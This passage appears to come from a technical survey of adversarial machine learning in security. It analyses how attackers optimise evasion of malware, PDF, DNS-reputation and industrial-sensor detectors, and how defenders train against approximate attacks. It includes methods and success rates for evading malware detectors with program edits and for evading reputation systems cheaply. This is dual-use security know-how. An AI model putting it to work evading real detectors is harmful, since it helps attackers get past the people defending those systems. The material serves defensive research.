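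Rewriting the gradient of the true payoff shows what the penalty should be:

∇u = (1 − c) [∇R − (R / (1 − c)) ∇c].

Maximizing the payoff works like a penalty method whose λ equals R/(1 − c) and changes as the attacker moves. On detector A, λ is 2 at x = 2 and about 11.4 at x = 8. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess λ when using gradient ascent on the payoff or its logarithm, log R + log(1 − c). The logarithm also keeps a strong gradient where the detector is almost certain to inspect.

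Other models treat detection as a constraint rather than a penalty in the attacker's objective. *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld, 2018) models an attacker who chooses where to post a malicious message and how to alter it to reach as many people as possible. The change must stay within a fixed limit, and no detector on the network may flag the result. If no version satisfies both conditions, the attacker posts the original.

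A multiplier method can handle such a limit. Suppose the probability of inspection may not exceed κ. After each step on R(x) − λ(c(x) − κ), the attacker updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(c(x) − κ)).

The penalty rises while the action is too risky and falls once it is safe. In a non-convex problem, this process may never converge, so the attacker should still score every point by the true objective and discard any that exceed the risk limit.

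### Step size, momentum and restarts

A large step can cross a valley, as in the last run on detector A, but it can also jump over a narrow peak. A common compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them when the payoff stops improving.

Momentum carries part of each step into the next:

v_{t+1} = μv_t + ∇u(x_t), x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + ηv_{t+1}).

The attacker behaves somewhat like a ball that builds up speed and can roll through small dips. This doesn't help on detector A. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, a run from x = 1 overshoots the lower peak, reaches about x = 3.03 and rolls back. The payoff at x = 4 is zero, and a ball released from rest can't cross a dip lower than its starting payoff, even without friction.

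A more direct remedy is to use restarts, where the attacker runs the algorithm from several random points and keeps the best result. On detector A, where a random start succeeds with probability 0.6, five starts all fail with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%.

That calculation requires the 0.6, which the analyst can work out only after finding both peaks. If only 0.1% of the range led to the better peak, five starts would miss it 99.5% of the time, and the attacker would need about 4,600 starts to reduce that to 1%. The five results would probably agree, which could make a poor attack look reliable.

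Extra features make the problem worse. Suppose the payoff is the sum of ten copies of detector A's payoff curve, one for each of ten features. Small-step PGD finds the best action only if all ten starting values are above 4, which has probability 0.6^10, or 0.6%. With twenty features, the probability is about 0.004%. An attacker who noticed that the features were independent could search them one at a time, but not every network has that structure.

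Petrova and colleagues use restarts to estimate the attacker's best response while training a detector. For n features, they draw 256n random actions, improve each by hill-climbing and keep the best. In the example with copies of detector A, 2,560 starts would almost certainly be enough for ten features, but 5,120 starts would find the best action for twenty features only about 17% of the time. The number of starts grows linearly with the number of features, while the share of good starting points can shrink exponentially.

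Mądry and colleagues tested restarts on a much larger scale. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate peaks of similar height, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not find much better peaks than PGD does, but acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. If the starting points that lead to such a peak made up 0.003% of the region, 100,000 restarts would find it about 95% of the time. The experiment provides almost no evidence about peaks reached from a much smaller share of the region, however high they are.

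### What convergence guarantees

The standard guarantee for gradient ascent applies to smooth objectives. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and the attacker takes plain gradient steps of size 1/L. If there are no limits on x, each step raises the payoff by at least ‖∇u(x_t)‖²/(2L). The total rise can't exceed the difference between the maximum u\* and the starting payoff u(x_0), so after T steps at least one of the points visited satisfies

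‖∇u(x_t)‖ ≤ √(2L(u\* − u(x_0)) / T).

The attacker is therefore guaranteed to visit a near-stationary point, where the payoff has almost no slope. Halving the bound on the slope takes four times as many steps. When x is constrained, the same result holds if the projected step divided by the step size replaces the gradient. An attacker at the edge of the allowed set may then stop even though the payoff still rises outside the set.

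The theorem guarantees only a near-stationary point, which may be the best action, a lower peak or a flat region. On the flat detector built from the graph puzzle, most starting points meet this guarantee before the attacker takes a step.

This limited guarantee does not fully cover the attacks in common use. Steps based only on the sign of the gradient stay the same length as the slope shrinks, so an attack with a fixed step size can oscillate around a peak forever. ReLU networks are also not smooth. At the best upload on detector A, the slope jumps from 2.1 to −2.1, so a rule that stops the attack only when the slope is near zero might never stop it at the global maximum.

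### Using benign data to escape flat regions

Flat regions caused trouble in early attacks on malware detectors. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) starts with a malicious file x_0 and minimises the detector's score g(x) within a distance d_max of x_0. The attacker aims for the lowest score rather than just an unflagged file, because the defender could catch a borderline file by slightly moving the threshold.

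They warn that the descent may end in a region where the training data had few examples. The detector's output there is largely arbitrary, and the file may or may not get through. They therefore add a term that rewards similarity to benign files:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ_i k((x − x_i)/h).

The sum runs over n benign files x_i. The function k is largest when x equals x_i and shrinks with distance at a rate set by h. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the whole term.

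A version of this term would help the attacker against detector A. Suppose benign uploads cluster at 8, and the attacker adds 25e^(−|x − 8|/4) to the payoff. The added slope more than cancels the payoff's fall between 2 and 4, so small steps from x = 1 lead all the way to 8. The term helps only when the benign data lie near good attacks. If benign uploads clustered at 1, it would keep the attacker there.

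Each iteration rescales the gradient of F to length 1, takes a step of size t against it, and projects the result if it is more than d_max from x_0. The algorithm returns the last point, even if an earlier one had a lower F. The stopping rule appears to contain a sign error. As printed, it stops the algorithm when F(x_m) − F(x_{m−1}) < ε, which is true after any step that lowers F. The intended rule is presumably to stop when F falls by less than ε.

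Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, each represented by about 100 keyword counts. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. The detectors had a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Without the benign-data term, the attack almost always got past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, with 5 to 10 added keywords. The neural networks seemed much more robust. For most malicious files, the descent stopped after a few steps because the score was almost flat.

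With the term included, the attack got past the neural networks far more often, but it became less effective against the linear detector, where the direct route was already best and imitation used up some of the allowance. An analyst who had tried only the version without the term could have concluded that neural networks were safer, when much of their advantage came from the attack getting stuck.

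The attack also worked without access to the detector's weights. In a second set of tests, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on 100 files labelled by the real one and attacked the substitute. When the attack left out the benign-data term, the resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it.

### Repeated linearisation for sensor attacks

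Some attackers must decide which features to change and by how much. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who falsifies sensor readings in an industrial plant. For each monitored sensor, a model predicts its reading from those of the other sensors, and the detector raises an alarm if the predicted and reported readings differ by more than a threshold. The attacker can compromise at most B sensors and wants to push the reading of one critical sensor as low as possible without raising an alarm. Changing one reading alters the predictions for others, so the attacker may have to falsify several readings consistently.

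If the predictors are linear, this is a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable for each sensor records whether the attacker compromises it. Such programs can be slow to solve, but standard solvers can return a proven optimum.

For neural networks, Ghafouri and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Replace each network with its linear approximation at the current readings.
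2. Solve the mixed-integer program, allowing only changes within a maximum step.
3. Check the solution against the real networks.
4. If it would raise an alarm, halve the maximum step and solve again. Otherwise, move to the solution.

The method runs once for each critical sensor and stops at a local optimum or after a maximum number of iterations. The check against the real detector guarantees that the final attack avoids the alarms, but not that it is the best one. Suppose an attacker uses this method on detector A and may upload any amount with c(x) ≤ 0.5. Starting from x = 1 with a maximum step of 4, the linear approximation shows no risk, so the attacker tries 5. The real detector's output there is 0.825, so the attacker halves the step and moves to 3, where the output is exactly 0.5. The linear approximation at 3 allows no further increase, so the search ends, even though a larger upload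 of about 8.57 would also have met the limit.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their attacks on a simulation of the Tennessee-Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. Falsified readings could drive the reactor's pressure above its safety limit of 3,000 kPa. The neural networks had 2 to 4 hidden layers of 10 to 20 units each. They predicted the readings of the five critical sensors more accurately than linear models did, but tended to allow larger attacks, often much larger.

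The program for linear detectors can be solved exactly, but the search for attacks on the networks is approximate and may miss better ones. If the solver reached the optimum for the linear models, the networks' true disadvantage on these tests is at least as large as the measured one.

The paper also includes a Stackelberg game in which the defender sets the alarm thresholds. The algorithm repeatedly lowers the threshold for the sensor where an attack does the most damage and raises the threshold for the one where an attack does the least, to offset the extra false alarms. It greatly reduced the impact of the attacks without increasing the total number of false alarms. But Ghafouri and colleagues tested it only with linear detectors, so the results don't show how well it works when the defender has to rely on the approximate attack.

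### Covering activity for a URL reputation service

Najman's 2019 thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Detecting Malicious Behavior in Network Security*, uses a gradient attack inside the game. The setting is a URL reputation service, which tells client software whether a web address is known to be dangerous. An attacker might query such a service to learn whether security companies have noticed a malicious site. A history containing only those queries could look suspicious, so the attacker adds extra queries, called covering activity, to disguise the main goal.

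Najman's attack combines PGD and FGSM to generate activity that hides the attacker's queries. The attacker needs the original queries, so the natural allowed set contains only additions to them, as with the PDF files. The payoff then depends on how well the additions hide the queries and on any penalty for making them.

The thesis starts from expected risk minimisation, the usual framework for training a classifier to make few costly errors on average, and combines it with a Stackelberg game. The result is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation problem contains another. In the notation used here, a problem of this kind has the form

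choose c to minimise the average of u(c, x\*(c)), subject to: false-positive rate ≤ φ,

where x\*(c) maximises u(c, x) for each attacker's goal. The outer problem belongs to the defender and the inner one to the attacker. Its solution is a randomised detector. Najman's learning algorithm replaces the inner maximum with the gradient attack, and the thesis describes its output as an approximation of a locally optimal detector.

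The experiments used real, legitimate data from the security company Trend Micro and attacks from Najman's algorithm. The adversarially trained detector outperformed an anomaly detector at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, or 10,000, 1,000 and 100 false alarms per million benign events. The thesis's abstract gives no detection rates, so it does not show how large the advantage was.

The detector also learned to recognise attacks that it had not seen in training. But those attacks came from the same algorithm as the training attacks, so the result shows only that the detector can generalise to new outputs of one policy. An attacker with a better search method or a different starting point might find covering activity very different from any in the training attacks.

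## Search methods for discrete and constrained attacks

Gradient methods assume that the attacker can change each feature by any small amount, but someone disguising a file, a packet or a domain registration usually can't. A program either calls a system function or does not, and a packet count is a whole number. Edits to malware must also leave it able to run. The attacker edits the program itself, not the features that the detector computes from it, so even if the gradient shows that raising a feature by 0.3 would lower the score, there may be no edit that raises it by that amount.

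### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, the set of real objects, from the feature space, the set of feature lists. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features φ(z). For images the distinction hardly matters, because the attacker can set every pixel separately. For software, φ is typically not invertible, so the attacker can't work backwards from features that evade the detector to a program that has them. It is typically not differentiable either, so the attacker can't use the detector's gradient to find which lines of code to change.

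The attacker's real task is to choose a sequence of edits T:

maximise u(c, φ(T(z))) over all permitted T.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of limit on T. The attacker must be able to make the edits, the edited object must still work as intended, it must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the edits must survive any cleaning the defender does before running the detector, such as deleting unused code.

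Edits also have side effects. Adding one function call to a program may require importing other code, which the detector counts as further features. An attacker who wants to change the features by δ ends up with φ(z) + δ + η, where η contains the side-effect features. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to the projection step in PGD. That projection moves to the nearest allowed point, but side effects follow no particular direction and may raise or lower the detector's score.

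They also prove that a real attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack can, as long as the limits on the features follow from the limits on the edits. The converse needs the much stronger assumption that each permitted change in the features results from some permitted edit.

### Searching badly and searching the wrong set

Let S be the set of actions the attacker can really take and Ŝ the set in the analyst's model. Write M(S) and M(Ŝ) for the highest payoffs in each, and û for the payoff that the search finds in Ŝ. Then

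M(S) − û = [M(S) − M(Ŝ)] + [M(Ŝ) − û].

The first bracket is the modelling error and the second is the optimisation error. Optimisation error is never negative, so a poor search can only understate the attacker's strength. Modelling error can have either sign, because the analysis understates that strength if Ŝ leaves out good attacks and may overstate it if Ŝ contains impossible ones.

Suppose that the attacker facing detector A can upload only in blocks of 5, so the only choices are 0, 5 and 10, with payoffs of 0, 0.875 and 0. An analyst who ignores the blocks and searches well reports the peak of 5.6 at x = 8, which is over six times the true maximum. An analyst who also ignores the blocks but whose search gets stuck at x = 2 reports a payoff of 2. This estimate is closer only because the search error partly cancels the error from ignoring the blocks, so a better optimiser would make it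 worse.

An attack algorithm gives a lower bound on the attacker's best payoff only if the attacker could carry out the action it returns. The exact maximum over a larger set, which also includes actions the attacker can't carry out, gives an upper bound, but an inexact search over that set gives neither bound.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked an undefended Windows malware detector in two ways. PGD on the features succeeded every time, while MalGuise, a tree search that edits the program itself while preserving its function, succeeded 13% of the time. Part of this gap may be due to access rather than the action set, because PGD used the detector's weights and MalGuise saw only its scores. However, training against either attack gave no protection against the other, so the feature-space attack was not simply a stronger version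 of the real one. On Android, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found that detectors retrained on feature-space attacks did up to 96% worse against real edited apps than detectors retrained on such apps.

Feature-space limits can also make the attacker look too weak. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a linear Android detector and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces the attacker to change more features. Their attack copies pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones, greedily choosing the pieces that most lower the detector's score. Every app it built without a software error evaded the targeted detector, hardened or not. Evading the hardened detector required more feature changes, but the apps' size and other overall statistics changed about as much as they did against the original detector, because one piece of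 copied code can add many features. A cap on the number of changed features would have made the hardening look more effective than it was.

### Rounding and flipping bits

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, represent each Windows program by 22,761 zeros and ones that record which system functions it calls. The attacker may add calls but not remove them. A program that lacks n of the functions therefore has 2^n allowed versions, far too many to list. The paper compares four ways of searching them for the version that most increases the detector's loss:

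- **Deterministic rounding** runs a multi-step gradient attack on values between 0 and 1, then sets each feature to 1 if it ends above a fixed threshold.
- **Randomised rounding** does the same with a separate random threshold for each feature, so a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.7.
- **Bit gradient ascent** works directly on zeros and ones. At each step it adds every missing feature whose slope is at least the root mean square of all the slopes, and it returns the best version visited.
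- **Bit coordinate ascent** is a greedy search that considers only the feature with the steepest slope at each step.

The add-only rule restricts all four. It may allow too many attacks, because it assumes the attacker can add any missing call without side effects. It also excludes attacks that hide existing calls, some of which Berger and colleagues tested on Android.

Each method adds its own optimisation error. Rounding can turn a good continuous solution into a bad discrete one. With blocks of 5 on detector A, the best continuous upload is 8, which rounds to 10 and has a payoff of zero, while an upload of 5 has a payoff of 0.875. The bit methods avoid rounding but use a local slope to predict the effect of a large jump. At x = 5, adding another block reduces the payoff to zero, but the slope of 1.05 predicts a gain of 5.25.

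Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran every method for 50 steps against a normally trained neural network, which missed 8.1% of unaltered malware. Both kinds of rounding and bit gradient ascent raised the evasion rate to 99.7%, but bit coordinate ascent reached only 41.7%. Because the detector and the allowed set were the same, the 58-percentage-point gap is all optimisation error. One likely cause is that coordinate ascent can change at most 50 features in 50 steps. But a similar method by Grosse and colleagues, which increases the network's output for "benign" instead of the loss, also reached 99.7%, so the objective may matter more.

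This error could badly mislead a defender. When Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained a network against coordinate ascent, that attack evaded it only 7.9% of the time, compared with 7.6% for unaltered malware, but deterministic rounding evaded the same network 99.5% of the time.

The choice of rounding rule alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, used three rules to round the continuous output of Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended Android detector. Two were the usual rules, a threshold of 0.5 and randomised rounding, and the better of these gave a success rate of 49.45%. The third was their own rule, which gave 100%. It sets features one at a time, starting with those that the continuous attack moved furthest, and stops as soon as the detector's classification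 changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack tends to make many small changes, and a threshold of 0.5 erases a change from 0 to 0.3. These tests stayed in feature space, so they measure how well each method searches but don't show whether a working app with those features exists.

### Learning which edits work

Another approach searches only over sequences of edits from a predefined list, chosen because they should leave the program working. The search needs no gradient. It can reach only the programs these edits produce within the edit and query limits, so the modelling error depends mainly on which edits are missing from the list.

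In *MAB-Malware* (2020), Song and colleagues treat the choice of edit as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) describes the scoring, which gives each edit two counts, α and β. If a modified file evades the detector, α rises by 1 for every edit in the file; otherwise, β does. The algorithm, Thompson sampling, uses these counts to draw a random estimate of each edit's success rate and favours the edits with high estimates.

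Suppose both counts start at 1. An edit that has worked in three of four trials then has an expected success rate of two thirds, but an untried edit still draws the higher guess a third of the time, so the search keeps exploring. Once a file evades the detector, a final stage removes any unnecessary edits. The bandit treats edits as independent, which speeds up learning but adds another source of error, because the search may miss edits that work only together or in a particular order.

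Reinforcement learning can take the file's current state into account. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that uses the file's features to select either the next edit or submission to the detector. Each edit and each failed submission carries a 1-point penalty, and the reward for success is larger than all the penalties combined. The policy trains on a stand-in detector, then attacks the real one, which returns only a verdict.

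McFadden and colleagues compare strategies for choosing edits by giving each strategy the same list of available edits. They tested seven Android detectors, several of them neural networks, with 20 queries per file. A learned policy, trained on a stand-in for the target detector, succeeded 96.6% of the time when the stand-in had the same design as the target but different training data. A greedy attack based on Pierazzi and colleagues' method succeeded 77.7% of the time, and choosing edits at random succeeded 62.6% of the time. Random choice from the same list was therefore enough for most of the learned policy's success. Training on a stand-in also introduces error, and the learned policy's success rate fell to 73.0% when the stand-in's design, features and training period all differed from the target's.

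Two other tests by McFadden and colleagues show how much attack success can be underestimated when the search is greedy or the list of edits is incomplete. They trained one neural detector, DRMD, to resist the greedy attack, which then succeeded only 12.2% of the time. The learned policy, with the same edits, succeeded 86.4% of the time. They also trained detectors against a learned attacker that had only half of the edits. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time on average, but one with the full list succeeded 91.3% of the time. They therefore caution that their success rates depend on the list and are not an upper bound.

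### Repeated training against a bandit attacker

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, use MAB-Malware as the attacker's search method in a bilevel problem like Najman's. They approximate the solution in rounds. In each round, the attacker runs MAB-Malware against the current detector, and the defender retrains on the original data plus the successful attacks from all earlier rounds. The rounds end when the attacker finds no new successful attacks.

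The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Small changes to a feature usually leave every vote unchanged, so a gradient attack would have no useful gradient. Jurečková and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of three malware families, using 250 malicious and 250 benign samples each time. They chose families on which MAB-Malware had already done well. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded each detector.

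| Malware family | Ordinary training | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of training was nearly enough for the Mokes detector but barely helped the DCRat detector. Against the DCRat detector, the attacker found 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds and none after that. The repeated training did not reduce accuracy on unmodified files for any family.

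The percentages fit test sets of only about 50 malicious files per family, and zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. Jurečková and colleagues also report that the average number of queries per successful attack on Strab's detector rose from 31 to 3,118. But a success rate of 1.89% fits one success in 53 attempts, so the 3,118 figure probably comes from a single file.

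Jurečková and colleagues describe the outcome as an ε-Nash equilibrium, with zero exploitability for Mokes and DCRat. This claim is too strong, because the experiments show only that MAB-Malware found no successful attack with its own edits and budget. A better attack might use a combination of edits that the bandit did not try, or an edit missing from its list. They leave neural networks to future work.

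### Time and money as constraints

A change may be possible but too slow or expensive to be worth making. *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems* (Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues) studies systems that score domain names by how trustworthy they appear. Many of the features describe a domain's surroundings, such as the other domains that share its addresses, so they can change even when the domain's owner does nothing. The mapping from registrations to features has no usable inverse or gradient, and the features take a lot of computation.

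Galloway and colleagues' attacker maximises the domain's score within limits on money and time. The actions' costs add up, but the attacker can take the actions in parallel, so only the slowest one counts towards the time limit. Even if each action added a fixed amount to the score, choosing the best affordable set would be a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Galloway and colleagues instead use hill climbing, which tries random actions and keeps those that raise the score. This adds an optimisation error, because the search rejects any action that would raise the score only once a later action is added.

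The actions interact. Against Galloway and colleagues' own detector, a random forest, one kind of action succeeded for 10% of malicious domains and another for 4%. Using both succeeded for 60%, compared with the roughly 14% expected if the two had worked independently.

An attacker with no money and one day could evade the detector an estimated 10% of the time. Spending $15 raised the estimate to 60%, and spending $10 over two weeks raised it to 100%. Evading a commercial system cost about the same. Some earlier researchers had argued that evasion would require a large investment in each domain. A game model built on that assumption would leave out affordable attacks and so underestimate the attacker. A model with no budget limit would include absurd attacks, such as linking a domain to every address on the internet.

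Removing the group of features behind the most effective attack made that attack less effective, but it also raised the false-positive rate by 427%. A defender with a fixed cap on false positives might therefore have to keep those features.

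## Training a detector against an approximate attacker

An attack policy also gives the defender a way to train. Let θ stand for the network's weights, u(θ, x) for the attacker's payoff from action x against the detector with those weights, and W(θ) for the highest payoff over all allowed x. The defender wants to make W(θ) as low as possible. The usual method, adversarial training, repeats four steps:

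1. Run the attack algorithm on the current detector to get an action x.
2. Hold x fixed and compute the gradient of u(θ, x) with respect to the weights.
3. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, which makes x less profitable.
4. Return to step 1 with the new weights.

In practice, each training round uses a batch of malicious events, each with its own attack, and some benign events to limit false positives. Najman trained a detector for the URL reputation service this way.

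The gradient in step 2 is computed with the attacker's best response held fixed, even though changing the weights also changes that response. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which the defender can safely ignore this change.

### Danskin's theorem and the wrong peak

Suppose the set of allowed actions is closed and bounded, and that u and its gradient with respect to the weights are continuous. Let X\*(θ) be the set of best responses to the current detector. If the weights move in a direction γ, then

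rate of change of W = maximum over x in X\*(θ) of γ · ∇_θ u(θ, x).

If there is only one best response x\*, then ∇W(θ) = ∇_θ u(θ, x\*). The defender can treat the attack as fixed when computing this gradient, because the attacker's adjustment to a tiny change in the weights has a negligible effect on the payoff.

The formula takes the maximum only over best responses. An attack stuck at a lower peak is not in X\*(θ), so its gradient measures how the height of that peak changes with θ, not how W changes. On detector A, suppose the defender trains the three output weights (0.5, −0.675 and 0.525) and the attack has settled at x = 2. All three hidden units output zero there, so the gradient is zero and training stops, although the attacker could still get 5.6. At the true best response, x = 8, the gradient is (−48, −32, 0), so a step against it would raise the first two weights and increase inspection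 at 8. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same failure, in which a suboptimal attack gives a zero direction and descent cannot proceed.

Training against an attacker that has found a local maximum instead of the global one can also make the detector worse. Suppose the defender inspects Dropbox uploads with probability θ and email attachments with probability 1 − θ. The attacker gains 5 from an undetected Dropbox upload and 10 from an undetected attachment.

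| θ | Payoff from Dropbox | Payoff from email | Attacker's true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best choice is θ = 1/3. But if training starts at 0.4 and the attack algorithm only finds the Dropbox route, every step raises θ. The payoff the defender measures falls from 3 to 0, while the true maximum rises from 4 to 10.

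Mądry and colleagues justify training on local maxima by applying the theorem to a smaller game, in which the attacker must stay in a region where the local maximum is the highest point. The training step does lower the attacker's best payoff in that game, but in the example above the game includes only Dropbox uploads. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks, but says adversarial training seems to work well in practice, at least against the type of attack used in training.

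### When several attacks tie

Even an exact best response may give the defender a bad update. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient at any best response lowers W if that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) disproves this with a counterexample, showing that the step can increase W however small the learning rate.

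Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a short example. The payoff is θδ, and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, so the attacker's maximum payoff is W(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a best response. If the attack algorithm returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a gradient descent step makes θ negative and raises W.

In that case θ = 0 was already optimal, so no step could have helped. The same failure can happen even when a helpful step exists. Suppose two attacks, P and Q, tie for best against a detector with two weights. P's payoff has gradient (2, 1) and Q's has gradient (−1, 1). A step of size s against P's gradient changes the weights by (−2s, −s), which cuts P's payoff by 5s but raises Q's by s. The attacker switches to Q and does better than before. Lowering only the second weight by s would have cut both payoffs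 by s.

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) to find such steps. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi collects several attacks on the same example and looks for the best weighted average of their gradients. In the example above, the shortest weighted average is one third of P's gradient plus two thirds of Q's, which is (0, 1). A step in the opposite direction lowers only the second weight.

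Ties matter more in detection games than this toy case might suggest. When observation is exact, the optimal detector makes the attacker indifferent among all uploads above a certain size, so successful training creates ties. Near-ties are also common in image classifiers, where Cevher shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end far apart but with similar losses.

The practical benefit of DDi is less clear. Latorre and colleagues tested it on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It improved robustness faster than PGD early in training when the networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common technique for rescaling signals inside a network). PGD still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

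### Convergence with an inexact attack

To bound the harm from an inexact attack, the defender needs a measure of how inexact it is. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose one that they call the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

FOSC(x) = maximum over allowed y of (y − x) · ∇u(x).

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the most the attacker could gain if the payoff continued in a straight line at its current slope. It is never negative, and zero means that no small move would improve the payoff to first order. If the payoff is concave in x, it never rises above that straight line, so FOSC is an upper bound on the attack gap.

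Wang and colleagues use FOSC to prove a convergence guarantee for the whole training loop. A simple bound of this type, without random sampling of the data, requires the payoff to be strongly concave in x. This means that it has a single peak and curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least μ. An attack with FOSC of at most δ then lies within √(δ/μ) of the best response. If the gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most K times the distance between two attacks, the defender's gradient is wrong by at most K√(δ/μ). After T steps of size 1/L,

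average of ‖∇W‖² ≤ 2LD/T + K²δ/μ.

Here D is the initial value of W minus its minimum, and L is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient of W can change. More training reduces the first term, but reducing the second requires better attacks.

FOSC is misleading for Detector A because the detector violates the concavity assumption. At x = 2.01, just past the lower peak, FOSC is only 0.02, although the attack gap is 3.6. At the true best response, the slope jumps from 2.1 to −2.1, so FOSC is 4.2 or 16.8, depending on which slope the software uses. A defender who judged attacks by FOSC would therefore prefer the attack at x = 2.01 to the best response.

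FOSC was still a useful guide on real image classifiers. Wang and colleagues grouped attacks on a network trained on CIFAR10 by FOSC, and the groups with lower FOSC fooled the network more often. They also found that using strong attacks early in training can make a network less robust. Using FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data, then switching to PGD, gave a more robust network than using PGD throughout. Their training method therefore starts with a loose FOSC target and tightens it steadily to zero.

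Other convergence results replace concavity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope can be near zero only where the payoff is near its global maximum. Detector A violates this condition too. In September 2026, Dong, Yao and Zhang removed both assumptions in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* by seeking a weaker kind of solution. This is a game-stationary point, a pair (θ, x) at which the payoff has zero slope for both players.

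Their method adds a penalty that measures how much the attacker could gain from a short move:

G(θ, x) = maximum over v of [u(θ, v) − (p/2)‖v − x‖²] − u(θ, x).

If p is large enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak in v, so gradient ascent can find it quickly. The penalty is zero exactly when the attacker's slope is zero. The algorithm minimises u + ρG over both θ and x, where ρ is a sufficiently large constant. It reaches combined slopes of at most ε after roughly 1/ε² gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires a smooth payoff, which rules out ReLU networks. It also requires a bounded search region and a regularity condition near the attacker's stationary points. In tests on problems with 3 and 30 variables, the method converged while ordinary gradient descent–ascent diverged.

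A game-stationary point may not include a good attack. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the attacker chooses u between −5 and 5, and its payoff is u²/2 when the defender's choice is fixed at the stationary point. The stationary action, u = 0, gives the lowest possible payoff, 0, while the best actions, u = ±5, give 12.5. A defender can therefore reach a game-stationary point without learning how exploitable the detector is.

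### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Attack algorithms often maximise a surrogate loss instead of the true objective. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that adversarial training then no longer solves the zero-sum game it is supposed to solve. The usual surrogate, cross-entropy, is an upper bound on the classification error (after suitable scaling), so a defender who lowers it also limits the error, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error unchanged.

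Their example compares two attacks on a ten-class classifier. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, but the cross-entropy is about 2.2. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which makes the classifier wrong with a cross-entropy of only about 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first attack, although only the second causes a misclassification.

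Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker maximises the margin, a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, over all wrong classes and all allowed changes. A successful attack exists exactly when the highest possible margin is positive, but checking this requires the global maximum. Their practical algorithm, BETA, runs a gradient attack for each wrong class and keeps the best result. Each of these attacks can stop at a local maximum, so BETA can miss the global one.

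On CIFAR10, training against 10-step PGD led to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks and then declines as training continues. Training against BETA largely avoided this. Against APGD, a stronger relative of PGD, the PGD-trained network was 44.36% accurate at its best checkpoint and 42.62% at the end of training. The network trained against 10-step BETA scored 44.32% and 44.12%. A defender who stops PGD training at the right time therefore does about as well on this test as one who trains against BETA. As an attack, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine robust networks. AutoAttack combines four attacks and requires much more computation.

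A later version of the paper also discusses work by Mianjy and Arora (2024) on two-class problems. Their attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy loss, and their training method has convergence guarantees.

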